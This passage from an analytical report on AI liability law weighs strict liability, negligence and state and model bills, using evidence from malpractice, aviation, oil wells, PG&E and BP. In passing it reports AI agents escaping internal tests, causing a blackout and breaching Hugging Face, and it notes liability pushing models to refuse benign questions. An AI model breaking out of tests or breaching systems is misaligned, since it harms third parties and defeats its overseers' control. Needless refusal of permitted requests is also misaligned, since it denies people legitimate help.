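Strict liability would also affect whether and when a company releases a model. Courts seldom examine that kind of decision in negligence cases. Weil points out that if a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, Weil expects courts to examine how a developer tested its model, but not whether it should have built or released the model at all.

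Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find that merely selling a product is negligent. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

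This shows that a developer can be found negligent for an outrageous release. It is less convincing about a close decision, such as whether to release a model in March or in September. Few frontier models will be too harmful for anyone to use, and strict liability would remove the defense that the developer took reasonable precautions.

Strict liability would also make some cases easier to prove. Under negligence law, a victim who shows that a developer carelessly skipped a test must usually also show that the test would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the model caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this advantage is small, because judges often relax the negligence requirement when the carelessness is clear. He also speculates that judges who hear no evidence of carelessness might become more demanding about causation, which would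 hurt some victims of careless developers.

### Whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous

Judges could adopt strict liability without a new statute. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger is already strictly liable when the rubble or the tiger hurts a neighbor, because the law regards these activities as "abnormally dangerous". Weil wants courts to treat frontier development in the same way. The *Second Restatement of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, lists six factors for a court to weigh:

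- The risk of harm is high. Developers' own warnings would help the victims here, but experts' estimates of the danger differ enormously.
- Any harm is likely to be great. This is the victims' easiest point, since a pathogen could kill thousands of people.
- Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Weil's case depends mostly on this factor, because the best safeguards available today may still fail.
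- The activity is uncommon. Only a few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them, so much depends on which activity the court considers.
- The activity is unsuitable for the place. This matters for blasting in a city and much less for software, though a victim could argue that hacking tests belong on computers with no internet connection.
- The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. This may be the victims' hardest point, because the same model could help doctors diagnose rare diseases.

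The *Third Restatement* reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil's paper on catastrophic risk argues that frontier training is clearly not in common usage because it takes so much computing power, so the main issue is the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan expects the common usage requirement to become harder to meet as more companies, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous abilities.

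Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires that a serious risk remain even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. That condition is hard to meet in cases of misuse, because a terrorist is not taking reasonable care. Courts have refused on similar grounds to hold gun sellers strictly liable, since the danger comes from improper use and not from the sale. The doctrine therefore fits AI agents that escape from a test better than terrorists' use of a released model.

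OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. The company took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible, and had to disclose several other breaches, according to Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks courts could extend existing doctrine to such incidents, but admits that they have traditionally applied it to injuries and property damage, not to stolen data or lost money.

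The American Law Institute may influence the outcome again, because it now has a project on civil liability for AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan as a reporter, one of the scholars who draft the project. In his own article, he opposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI capabilities.

### Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute

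A legislature could settle the argument by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill from July that any state could adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm above any of four thresholds: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

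The bill applies to development and training as well as release, so liability does not require a sale. It would therefore cover the regional blackout caused by agents that broke out of an internal test, which the AI LEAD Act might not. It would probably also cover the use of a stolen model to attack hospitals, because it contains no exception for theft. The victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

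The thresholds apply either to a single event or to the total harm one developer's models cause in 12 months. If a company's chatbots gave bad medical advice that led to 100 separate deaths in a year, the company would be strictly liable for all of them, even though this is not a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. But an engineered virus that killed 12 people before doctors contained it might fall below every threshold. The bill would then impose no strict liability, although such near misses are the only cases in which a developer could be made to pay for uncompensable risks.

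The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), sets no minimum level of harm for liability. It would declare frontier models to be products under state law and treat their developers as manufacturers. A victim would have to show a defect, and distributors and deployers could share the liability if they helped cause the harm.

The second bill also covers more companies than its supporters suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary for legislators, describes the models the bill covers as trained with 10^26 computing operations. But the bill's text defines a frontier developer as a company that has carried out a training run above that level or that develops or controls a model with broad abilities that could kill someone without meaningful human control. A startup with a much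 smaller model could easily meet the second condition. The ARCH Act requires both the large training run and a dangerous model, so it would not cover a developer that learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

Both bills would void contracts that make other companies pay a frontier developer's damages. Suppose a hospital software company with $3 million in assets agreed to cover any claims against the developer whose model it used. The contract would shift liability to a company that could neither fix the model nor pay for a disaster. Voiding the contract would return liability to the developer, which is better able to prevent the harm. Both bills would also bar the defense that the model acted on its own, and California has already enacted a law that does this.

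### Trout's capped and exclusive liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system modeled on nuclear power liability, in which frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences". These are events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have", so they include near misses, which the ARCH Act leaves out. A law could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of weapon or the infrastructure affected. Developers would lose most defenses, but could still argue that victims had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses.

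Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. After a blackout, they could not also sue the cloud provider or the company that deployed the agent. This would reduce legal costs and mean that insurers need not cover several companies for one accident. But the risk of being sued would no longer give large cloud providers a reason to check a developer's safety work.

The liability cap is the most controversial part of the proposal. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase what it could lose. Trout suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

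A $200 billion cap now looks low for the richest developers. The earlier precaution halves a 0.1% yearly risk of a $5 trillion disaster. If insurance premiums accurately reflected the risk, a strictly liable developer would pay up to $100 million a year for this precaution under that cap, four times what a company with $50 billion at stake would pay without the proposal. But OpenAI's owners, with $1.25 trillion at stake, would pay up to $625 million without a cap, so the cap would make them less careful unless the law set it much higher. Less activity may be worth having if it means that a company delays a dangerous model.

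### State bills that would limit liability

Some states are considering the opposite approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer could instead meet the publication requirements by accepting the European Union's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

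The precaution in the earlier example costs $400 million a year, and a developer that skips it faces $500 million in expected liability under an ordinary negligence rule. If liability instead required recklessness, and a court would consider the omission reckless only one time in five, the expected liability would fall to $100 million and the developer would skip the precaution.

Other state proposals fall between these extremes. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois and New York that would apply product liability to AI, and proposals elsewhere to protect companies that follow recognized risk management practices.

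In 2024, Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047, a California safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the governor later vetoed. According to Weil, the company opposed the bill as written and preferred to hold developers liable after an actual catastrophe if their safety protocols had fallen short of best practices. Weil objected that best practices might not be good enough, and that waiting for a catastrophe would be useless if it killed everyone.

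| Proposal | Who pays | For what | Standard | Limit on damages | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | Developers | Foreseeable harm from the inherent dangers of frontier AI | Strict, with punitive damages for near misses | None | The harm was unforeseeable or came from some other danger |
| Trout | The developer alone | Catastrophes and near misses that the law defines | Strict | A cap above the developer's own assets | Victims wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their losses |
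| ARCH Act, Future of Life Institute | All frontier developers that contributed to the model | Harm above the thresholds | Strict | None | The model did not cause the harm, or the developer's contribution was too remote |
| Product bill, Future of Life Institute | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective model | Defect | None | No defect, or someone else altered the model unforeseeably |
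| Illinois bill, Illinois General Assembly | Developers that were reckless or did not publish | Critical harms | Recklessness, for developers that publish | Immunity if the developer meets the conditions | Publication of a protocol and a report |

### Whether "defect" brings negligence back

Proving a defect in a product liability case can require almost the same evidence as proving negligence, even though product liability is nominally strict. The Future of Life Institute bill would have courts consider whether the developer's security was "reasonable" and whether its testing was reasonable in scope, rigor and independence. A developer that could show both would have a fair chance of avoiding liability for an accident that nobody knew how to prevent. The institute seems aware of the problem, since its case for the other bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026),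 calls proof of a defect "a significant hurdle" for victims.

The product bill has one provision that helps address the fear that developers will avoid collecting evidence against themselves. It would require them to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could presume that any records they failed to produce were unfavorable to them.

Courts could make the defect test stricter by treating any obvious malfunction as a defect, but this might penalize companies that add safety measures. The only purpose of a filter for pathogen-making instructions is to block them, so every failure counts as a malfunction, however well the developer designed the filter, while a company that never built one has no such malfunction. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this penalty a "perfection tax".

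*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* proposes basing liability on malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. This standard may work for a chatbot that encourages its user to commit suicide. It is harder to apply to a pathogen made with a model's help, because most of the victims would never have used the model or expected anything of it.

### Paying for a criminal's misuse

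Ramakrishnan gives two examples where he thinks strict liability for misuse would be absurd. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a model makes sending email more efficient, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to many more computers. Nobody would hold a programming teacher liable for the theft, and the developer has done little more than the teacher.

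Legislators could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. But Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line consistently. A model that can attack a power grid on its own probably qualifies, while one that finds flaws in simple code probably doesn't. A model that finds flaws in sophisticated code is somewhere in between, and it also helps utilities repair their systems.

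The ARCH Act bases liability on the size of the harm and the model's overall capabilities, not on the particular ability a criminal used. If a criminal's malicious emails shut down a region's hospitals, the developer of a frontier model could be liable even if the model had only sent them faster. A victim would have to prove that the attack would have failed without the extra speed, and that requirement might be the developer's best protection.

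The argument for holding developers liable for misuse is stronger when they can distinguish criminals from other users. Weil observes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas developers can build safeguards into a model that block some dangerous uses and still allow legitimate ones. A terrorist who uses a model to kill people usually can't pay for the deaths and may not care about being sued, so the threat of damages could give only the developer a reason to prevent them.

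### Developers that receive only part of the benefit

Strict liability can deter too much when a company pays for all the harm it causes but receives only some of the benefit. Suppose a model earns its developer $2 billion a year and gives other people $8 billion in benefits that they do not pay for, such as earlier diagnoses. If it also causes $3 billion of expected harm, society gains a net $7 billion. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion, so it would withdraw the model.

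Weil would solve this with grants, tax credits or prizes for valuable kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a model responds to particular questions. If a parent asks about the safe dose of a common medicine, a developer that must pay whenever someone misuses the answer has a reason to make the model refuse, however large its subsidy. This objection applies fully to ordinary injuries. It would matter less under a law confined to catastrophes, though much of it could still apply under the ARCH Act, which counts deaths over a year.

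For the largest disasters, strict liability would usually deter too little rather than too much. Suppose the $3 billion of expected harm comes from a disaster that would cost ten times what the developer could pay. The developer then expects to pay only $300 million a year, which is less than its $2 billion in earnings, so it keeps the model available. It would do so until the expected harm reached $20 billion, twice the model's total benefit, even though it receives only a fifth of that benefit.

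Ramakrishnan also worries that under strict liability, a company's top lawyer could no longer argue that better testing might save the company from bankruptcy, and that managers who are less used to thinking about such risks might have more influence over its decisions.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

The ARCH Act would make a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified copies. But the developer could expect to escape many claims, because victims often can't tell which downloaded model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives companies a perverse reason to publish weights instead of running a service that keeps logs. Negligence weakens that incentive in a way strict liability does not, because a jury could decide that publishing the weights was careless.

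Publishing weights can also increase risk in ways that no victim could sue over. If a release by Meta helped Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI might rush to release a dangerous model in response. Weil accepts that a court could not hold Meta liable for any resulting accident, and thinks the problem may justify direct regulation of open releases.

The Future of Life Institute bill would apply to any model that someone can access from the state, so developers could not avoid liability by basing themselves abroad. Collecting damages from a developer with no assets in the United States would be harder. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that one with China is feasible.

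The ARCH Act makes this problem worse by exempting deployers, distributors and cloud providers. If an American company sold access to a Chinese model that caused a catastrophe, the victims could sue only the Chinese developer under the act. They would need other laws to sue the American company. The institute's product bill would let them sue both the developer and the American company if the model was defective and the American company's conduct had helped cause the harm.

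### Whether liability should be central

In a 2024 article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government creates proper regulation. By Weil's account, they thought tort law could not deal adequately with very large harms, and that courts might develop it too slowly. They also worried that irrational developers would ignore the threat of lawsuits and that strict liability might hinder innovation.

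Weil replied that liability should be the "centerpiece" because the main problem is that developers do not pay for the risks they create. He contrasted AI with climate change, where officials can estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide but can't trace a particular flood to a particular power plant, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, he argued, it is hard to measure the risk in advance but often possible to trace an accident to a particular system. Regulators can require safety practices that already work but are poorly placed to make companies invent better ones.

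The comparison is persuasive for accidents like the agents' escape, where investigators can identify the developer. It is weaker for a pathogen made with a downloaded model, which may be no easier to trace than the flood. Weil himself would use regulation and government help to protect models from foreign states. He would also use public funding for safety research, because its benefits spread to companies that did not pay for it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which tool to rely on more.

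Ramakrishnan has since become more doubtful about relying on liability. In September 2024, he suggested in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026, he thought they were emerging, and he wanted officials or independent experts to have the legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone was hurt. He also suggested that legislatures consider making directors personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe and had not hired independent investigators. Personal liability, like the threat of prison, could deter managers where damages against the company would not.

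Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, instead propose different approaches for different harms, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and no liability at all. An important advantage of judge-made law is that a court can apply negligence to a new kind of accident even if Congress has never discussed it. *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* (Abraham, 2026), a November podcast with both scholars, takes its title from this advantage.

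A court's decision may come years after the developer chose how carefully to test the model, so Weil wants legislatures to settle the liability rules in advance.

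## What studies of other dangerous industries found

Nobody has yet measured whether the threat of lawsuits makes AI developers more careful, but economists and lawyers have studied the question in other industries for decades. They usually compare people affected by a change in the law with people who were not. If one state makes it harder to sue hospitals and its neighbor does not, and patient injuries then rise 12% in the first state and 2% in the second, the new law may explain the ten-percentage-point difference.

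Studies conflict even on car accidents, which are common enough to count easily. Some places replaced lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance, which should have reduced the financial penalty for careless driving. According to a review by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom on the legal site Jotwell, some researchers found that road deaths rose markedly after the switch in New Zealand and Quebec, while others who compared American states found no effect.

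### Doctors who became harder to sue

Medical malpractice has attracted the most research. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that certain non-fatal injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted such caps. The working paper that Jotwell reviewed compared the five states with 26 others and found an increase of 10% to 15% across a broad range of avoidable injuries.

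The increase was gradual, as one would expect if hospitals slowly relaxed their standards. It included both mistakes that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery, and mistakes that seldom do, such as bloodstream infections from catheters. Deaths did not visibly increase. Black told the trade publisher Relias Media that the additional mistakes hospitals make after a cap are not serious enough to kill patients.

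The injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Something else may also have changed in the five states at the same time. Black also suggested that doctors who worry less about lawsuits may attempt riskier procedures, which would raise the number of injuries even if no doctor became careless.

The caps' effect is surprising because the financial threat to doctors was already weak. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. Insurance covers most of the payments that are made, and a doctor's premium usually does not depend on past claims. A frontier developer that paid damages from its own cash would face a much stronger threat.

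Most studies of malpractice, however, have found no such effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability was not associated with better care. Twelve of the studies used measures such as patient injuries or satisfaction. Seven of those found no connection with liability, and five found one in some of their analyses.

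Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the use of health care without making patients worse off. A hospital association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but its conclusion is close to that of Mello and colleagues. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study with no clear result may have too little data to detect a real effect.

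Their review found more encouraging results where states limited patients' right to collect the full damages from any one defendant, such as the hospital where a careless doctor worked. Six findings on childbirth show better care after the change, three show no difference, and none shows worse care. This is plausibly because careless doctors could no longer leave most of the damages for someone else to pay.

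This supports making each careless company pay for its own share of an AI accident, but not letting a jury assign 90% of the blame for a pathogen attack to a terrorist, as the AI LEAD Act might. Insurance paid the doctor's share, but nobody would pay the terrorist's, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the attack.

### Precautions that protect the defendant

Even when liability changes what people do, it may not make anyone safer. Active-duty American soldiers can't sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) used this difference to compare patients who could sue with similar patients who could not. Several base hospitals also closed during the study period, which left some soldiers newly able to sue.

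Soldiers who could not sue received about 5% less hospital care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Their death and readmission rates were no worse. The study used records covering nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Frakes and Gruber, who conducted it, call the evidence for lower spending "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a fixed salary, and soldiers are healthier than most patients, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

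The extra tests seem to have protected doctors more than patients. Frontier developers may likewise be tempted to adopt safety measures that protect themselves more than the public, which Chan calls "algorithmic defensive design". An increase in safety spending after a liability law would therefore be weak evidence that the law had made a catastrophe less likely.

### Small planes and the people who fly them

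The AI bills resemble product liability law more than malpractice law. In 1994, Congress exempted manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, examined how accident risk changed when planes reached that age. The end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

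The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. The likely explanation is therefore that owners and pilots became more careful because they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer after a crash. The study doesn't show how liability affects the care a manufacturer takes in designing a new plane, which is the closer comparison for a developer training a new model.

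Unlike these pilots, most victims of an AI catastrophe, such as a family in a city where a pathogen is spreading, could do little to protect themselves, whether or not they had the right to sue. But a company that runs an AI agent resembles a pilot, because it can watch the agent and limit what it does. If only the developer has to pay for accidents, as in Trout's proposal and the ARCH Act, the company running the agent may supervise it less.

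Liability can also affect safety by keeping new products off the market. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the liability costs of small aircraft rose 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, so people kept flying old ones, and that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The estimate assumes that liability caused the whole fall in sales, although a deep recession and high interest rates also hurt the industry in the early 1980s.

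Strict liability could similarly push some customers from an American developer's service to a free downloadable model, which might have weaker safeguards. The effect of delaying new models is less clear. A new plane is usually safer than the one it replaces, while a new frontier model may have better safeguards but also more dangerous abilities. If the more dangerous abilities outweigh the better safeguards, a delay reduces the risk.

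### Oil wells that nobody would clean up

The judgment-proof model predicts that companies will take too little care if they cannot pay for the damage they cause. Many American oil wells belong to small firms that often run only one or a few wells and can avoid cleanup costs by going bankrupt, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. A 2001 Texas law made this harder by requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their assets. Insurers based premiums on a firm's finances and safety record, according to an American Economic Association summary.

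*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compared how small and large drillers responded. Small firms' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less oil. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some expensive wells that may have done more harm than good stopped producing. An earlier draft estimated that about 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately, and that the smallest 80% of those that stayed cut their output by about 4%.

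The Texas law increased what a driller could lose, but it also gave insurers a reason to check drillers and the power to price some of them out of business. The study therefore can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Part of the improvement also came from careless firms leaving the industry rather than becoming more careful.

In Texas, production moved to larger firms that were also cleaner, but that part of the result might not carry over to frontier AI. If a small laboratory closed because it couldn't afford insurance, its customers would probably move to a company such as OpenAI or Google. These companies could pay more after an accident, but they also train some of the most capable models, and nobody has shown that they are more careful than small laboratories.

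### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* produced the opposite change. Before then, when a subsidiary polluted a site and then became insolvent, some federal courts had made the parent company pay for the cleanup if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. The Supreme Court ruled that the parent would have to pay only if it had run the polluting facility itself or had abused the legal separation between the companies.

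About half of the country's plants were in places where courts already followed a narrow rule, so the decision changed little for them. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared these plants with the others, with records from nearly 7,000 parent companies. In the five years after the decision, toxic pollution of the ground rose about 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to plants elsewhere. At plants with publicly traded parents, it rose about 17%.

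The details fit the theory well. Plants with no parent company did not pollute more, which suggests a change in the local economy did not cause the increase in pollution. The increase came from subsidiaries with poor credit, which were the most likely to leave a cleanup bill unpaid. Parents close to financial distress responded about three times as strongly as healthier ones.

The plants did not produce measurably more goods. They polluted more because they invested less in preventing pollution, through measures such as better equipment and process controls. By Akey and Appel's main estimate, plants made these improvements 15% to 17% less often. Much of the cost of such equipment doesn't depend on how much a plant produces, so a company can save money by skipping it without changing anything its customers would notice. The same is true of much AI safety work. A developer that cuts a $50 million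 testing program can still sell the same model to the same customers.

Companies reported the pollution figures themselves, and nearly 85% of the reports showed no ground pollution. Akey and Appel also can't prove that pollution at the two groups of plants would have changed similarly without the ruling, though it had followed similar trends before it. The percentages compare changes on a logarithmic scale, so they only roughly describe the extra pounds of waste.

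Even so, this is probably the most relevant of these studies for a technology company that might put its frontier research in a thinly funded subsidiary. The parent companies responded to a change in who would pay for a disaster at an insolvent company, and the question of who would pay is also the main problem with AI liability. The sums could also be large. The government claimed cleanup costs of $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, but both went bankrupt and it recovered only a fraction.

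Akey and Appel also cite earlier work in which strict liability was associated with fewer environmental accidents. But they mention Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who studied DuPont's release of a toxic chemical and argued that companies may fully understand their legal exposure and still decide that polluting is worth it.

### PG&E and the fires in California

Statistical studies mostly cover harms that companies could have paid for, but the electric utility PG&E faced a loss close to everything it was worth. PG&E serves most of northern California, where courts make utilities pay for property that their equipment burns, even if the utilities were not careless. It had a lot to lose, since its shares were worth about $36 billion in the fall of 2017.

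On November 8, 2018, a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was almost 100 years old. The fire that followed killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. That fire and others from 2017 left PG&E facing more than $30 billion in possible liabilities, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

The prospect of liability had not made PG&E careful enough. A federal judge found that it had fallen behind on trimming trees near its lines while paying $4.5 billion in dividends. The judge was supervising the company's probation for crimes related to a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in 2010. PG&E had already paid $1.6 billion in regulatory penalties for that disaster, so its managers knew what neglected equipment could cost. Two days before the Paradise fire, the company warned customers that it might cut their power because of high winds, but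 it decided to leave the power on.

The threat was weaker than it looked partly because PG&E could hope to pass the damages on to its customers. California regulators let a utility recover damages through higher electricity prices if it had managed its system prudently. That hope faded in November 2017, when the regulators refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge its customers $379 million for fires from ten years earlier. PG&E then had less than a year to fix its lines before the Paradise fire.

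San Diego Gas & Electric is the better example of deterrence. Claims from its 2007 fires came to about $2.4 billion. The company then built a dense network of weather stations, strengthened its lines and began shutting off power in dangerous winds. Its equipment has not started a fire on that scale since. PG&E was subject to the same law and could see what San Diego Gas & Electric was doing, but it did not begin such shutoffs until 2018. This suggests that companies learn more from their own losses than from another company's, although San Diego Gas & Electric also has a much smaller area to protect.

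PG&E changed its behavior after the bankruptcy. In October 2019, it cut power to more than two million people to avoid starting fires. The judge and the regulators were also pressing for changes, so the change can't be credited to liability alone. The shutoffs resembled the extra tests that doctors order to protect themselves from lawsuits. PG&E could owe billions for a fire but nothing for food that spoiled during a shutoff, and the California Supreme Court later ruled that customers could not sue over the blackouts. The company therefore had a reason to cut the power more often than was worthwhile.

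Many victims did not recover their full losses. PG&E agreed to pay $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion for a trust to compensate individuals. Half of the trust's money came as PG&E shares, which sold for less than the victims had hoped. The trust has paid about 70% of each approved claim, so someone with an approved claim of $500,000 for a lost house was about $150,000 short, even though the company survived.

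In July 2019, California created a $21 billion wildfire fund, with half of the money coming from electricity customers and half from the shareholders of the state's three largest utilities. The fund pays fire claims once a utility has covered roughly the first $1 billion in a year. The utility has to repay the fund only if it acted imprudently, and its repayments over three years are capped at 20% of its shareholders' investment in its power lines. A utility with $15 billion invested would owe at most $3 billion. The cap does not apply if the utility consciously disregarded safety.

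This is an example of the "net" ARI described. It pays victims faster and keeps the electricity company in business, but it also reduces what a careless company can lose. To try to offset this, California guarantees the cap only to utilities with a state safety certificate, which requires an approved fire plan and executive pay tied to safety. The fund was also small for its purpose. After a single fire near Los Angeles in January 2025, legislators worried that claims could exhaust it and voted to add another $18 billion.

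### The cap on damages before Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Federal law required BP to pay for the whole cleanup but capped its liability for other damages, such as the lost income of fishing crews and hotels, at $75 million. The cap would not apply if BP had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule.

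BP waived the cap within weeks of the disaster and paid well over $10 billion to businesses and individuals, more than 130 times the cap. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion before tax, but that total includes cleanup costs and fines, which the cap never covered.

A cap this low could have greatly affected BP's precautions. The company had brought in a crew to test the cement that sealed the well, but sent the crew home without running the test. The test would have cost about $128,000 plus perhaps half a day of rig time, or around $600,000 in total. The next table shows how much the test would have had to reduce the chance of a blowout to be worth that price, depending on what BP expected a blowout to cost.

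| Expected cost of a blowout to BP | Reduction in the chance of a blowout that justifies the test |
|---|---|
| $75 million (capped damages only) | 1 in 125 |
| $14 billion (roughly what BP spent on the response and cleanup) | 1 in 23,000 |
| $65 billion (the eventual total) | 1 in 108,000 |

BP's managers probably did not rely on the cap. They would have had to pay for the cleanup in any case, and that expense alone justified almost any $600,000 precaution. More likely, the engineers believed the cement was sound. The test might not have proved them wrong. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that many of BP's risky decisions had saved time and money, and that the company had no adequate way of checking whether the savings were worth the danger. In 2014, a federal judge ruled that BP had been grossly negligent, so the cap would not have protected it anyway.

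BP had also paid for an earlier disaster, a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. The company set aside $1.6 billion to compensate victims. This was a much stronger warning than most companies receive, but it came from a different part of the business and did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon blowout five years later.

A closer warning came four months before the spill, when Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, almost lost control of a North Sea well in a similar way. The crew closed the well in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but according to the presidential commission, they never reached the crew in the Gulf. Because nobody had been hurt, there was no victim to sue, and Weil's punitive damages would not have applied. A rule requiring companies to report such events, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, might have been more useful than liability.

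BP could pay because it was worth around $180 billion before the spill. Many smaller companies drilling in the Gulf would have gone bankrupt, leaving victims and taxpayers to cover most of the damage. After the spill, some senators proposed raising the cap to $10 billion or removing it. Opponents argued that only the largest oil companies could then afford to drill, and the proposals failed. Regulators later adjusted the cap for inflation, to about $134 million.

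The PG&E and BP cases show that large potential liabilities do not guarantee safety, but they can't show how many disasters those liabilities prevented, because both companies are famous for precautions that failed. A utility that replaced a worn hook for fear of lawsuits would not appear in any history of disasters.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI

The clearest lesson for AI law is to stop companies from shifting the losses they cause onto others. The *Bestfoods* result doesn't depend on anything specific to the chemical industry. If Congress wanted liability to influence a large technology company, it could make the parent liable for a subsidiary that trains frontier models. That would matter much less for an independent laboratory such as Anthropic, which has no richer parent to pay damages.

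The size of the effects is harder to apply to frontier AI. The 5% to 15% increases in pollution or injuries followed fairly modest changes in the law. Doctors in the five states could still be sued after the caps, and polluting subsidiaries still had to pay for cleanups if they had the money. Moving from almost no liability to full liability might have a much larger effect. But none of the studies measured a change in the probability of a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

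People in these industries also knew which precautions to take. A surgical team can count its sponges before closing the patient, and a utility can trim trees near its power lines. A developer worried about an AI system escaping human control could fund research or delay the release, but it may have no proven precaution to take. The studies mostly measured whether people used existing methods, so they provide little evidence for Weil's argument that strict liability would lead developers to invent better ones.

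The harm was also easier to trace. Investigators found that a broken hook on a PG&E power line had started the Paradise fire, and it was clear from the start that the oil in the Gulf was coming from BP's well. A developer whose model terrorists could download and use anonymously would have less reason to fear a lawsuit than PG&E or BP did.

Frequency is the hardest difference to overcome. If ten frontier developers each ran a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe every year, there would be one catastrophe per century on average. A liability law that halved the risk would reduce that to one every two centuries, and researchers would need centuries of data to tell whether the law had worked.

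Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as agents breaking out of tests, before and after a liability law took effect. This would be worth doing, but a fall in small incidents might be weak evidence about the largest risks. In medicine, Zabinski and Black found that certain non-fatal injuries increased after states capped malpractice damages, while deaths did not visibly increase.

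In California, the experience of paying for a disaster seems to have mattered more than the written law. San Diego's utility faced the same liability rule before and after 2007, but it made its largest safety improvements only after it had paid for one. A frontier developer could learn the same way, but only if its first serious accident is small enough for the company to survive.

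## Insurance requirements and what insurers are willing to cover

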